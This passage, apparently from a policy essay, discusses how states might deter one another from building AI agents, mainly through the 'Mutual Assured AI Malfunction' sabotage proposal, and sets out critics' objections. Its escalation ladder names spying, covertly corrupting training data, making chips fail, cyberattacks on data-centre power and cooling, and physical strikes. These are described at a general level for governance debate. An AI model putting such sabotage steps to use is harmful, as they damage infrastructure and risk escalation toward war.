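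No court can impose such penalties on a major power. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists responses ranging from doing nothing to sanctions, retaliatory breaches and military action. Sanctions might deter a state that wants agents for economic growth, but would probably have less effect on one that expects agents to bring military dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it could succeed. Unlike a fine or a sanction, successful sabotage would stop the state from gaining dominance as well as punish it for trying.

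They describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. A state would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If this didn't work, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems. The next steps are physical attacks on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are hard to protect. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think the threat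 of sabotage would itself give states a reason to agree to inspections.

Critics doubt that the standoff would stay stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which suggests that sabotage has limits.

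*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to stop hackers and saboteurs, rivals could lose these milder options and have to rely on threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state might then doubt that its rival would start a war over a data centre, or it might attack early for fear of losing its chance.

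A large run that trains a permitted tool can look the same from outside as one that trains an agent, so a state could bomb the wrong data centre. That would be more serious than a mistake under an ordinary penalty system, because a regulator could restore a wrongly suspended licence, whereas a strike might start a war before the mistake was discovered.

Under a tool-only rule, sabotage would be most useful against a huge project to train a new leading model, which intelligence services would have a good chance of finding. It would be much less useful against a team that used 100 chips to turn an existing model into an agent. The team could restore its weights from a copy after a cyberattack, and few governments would risk a war over a site that small, even if they could find it.
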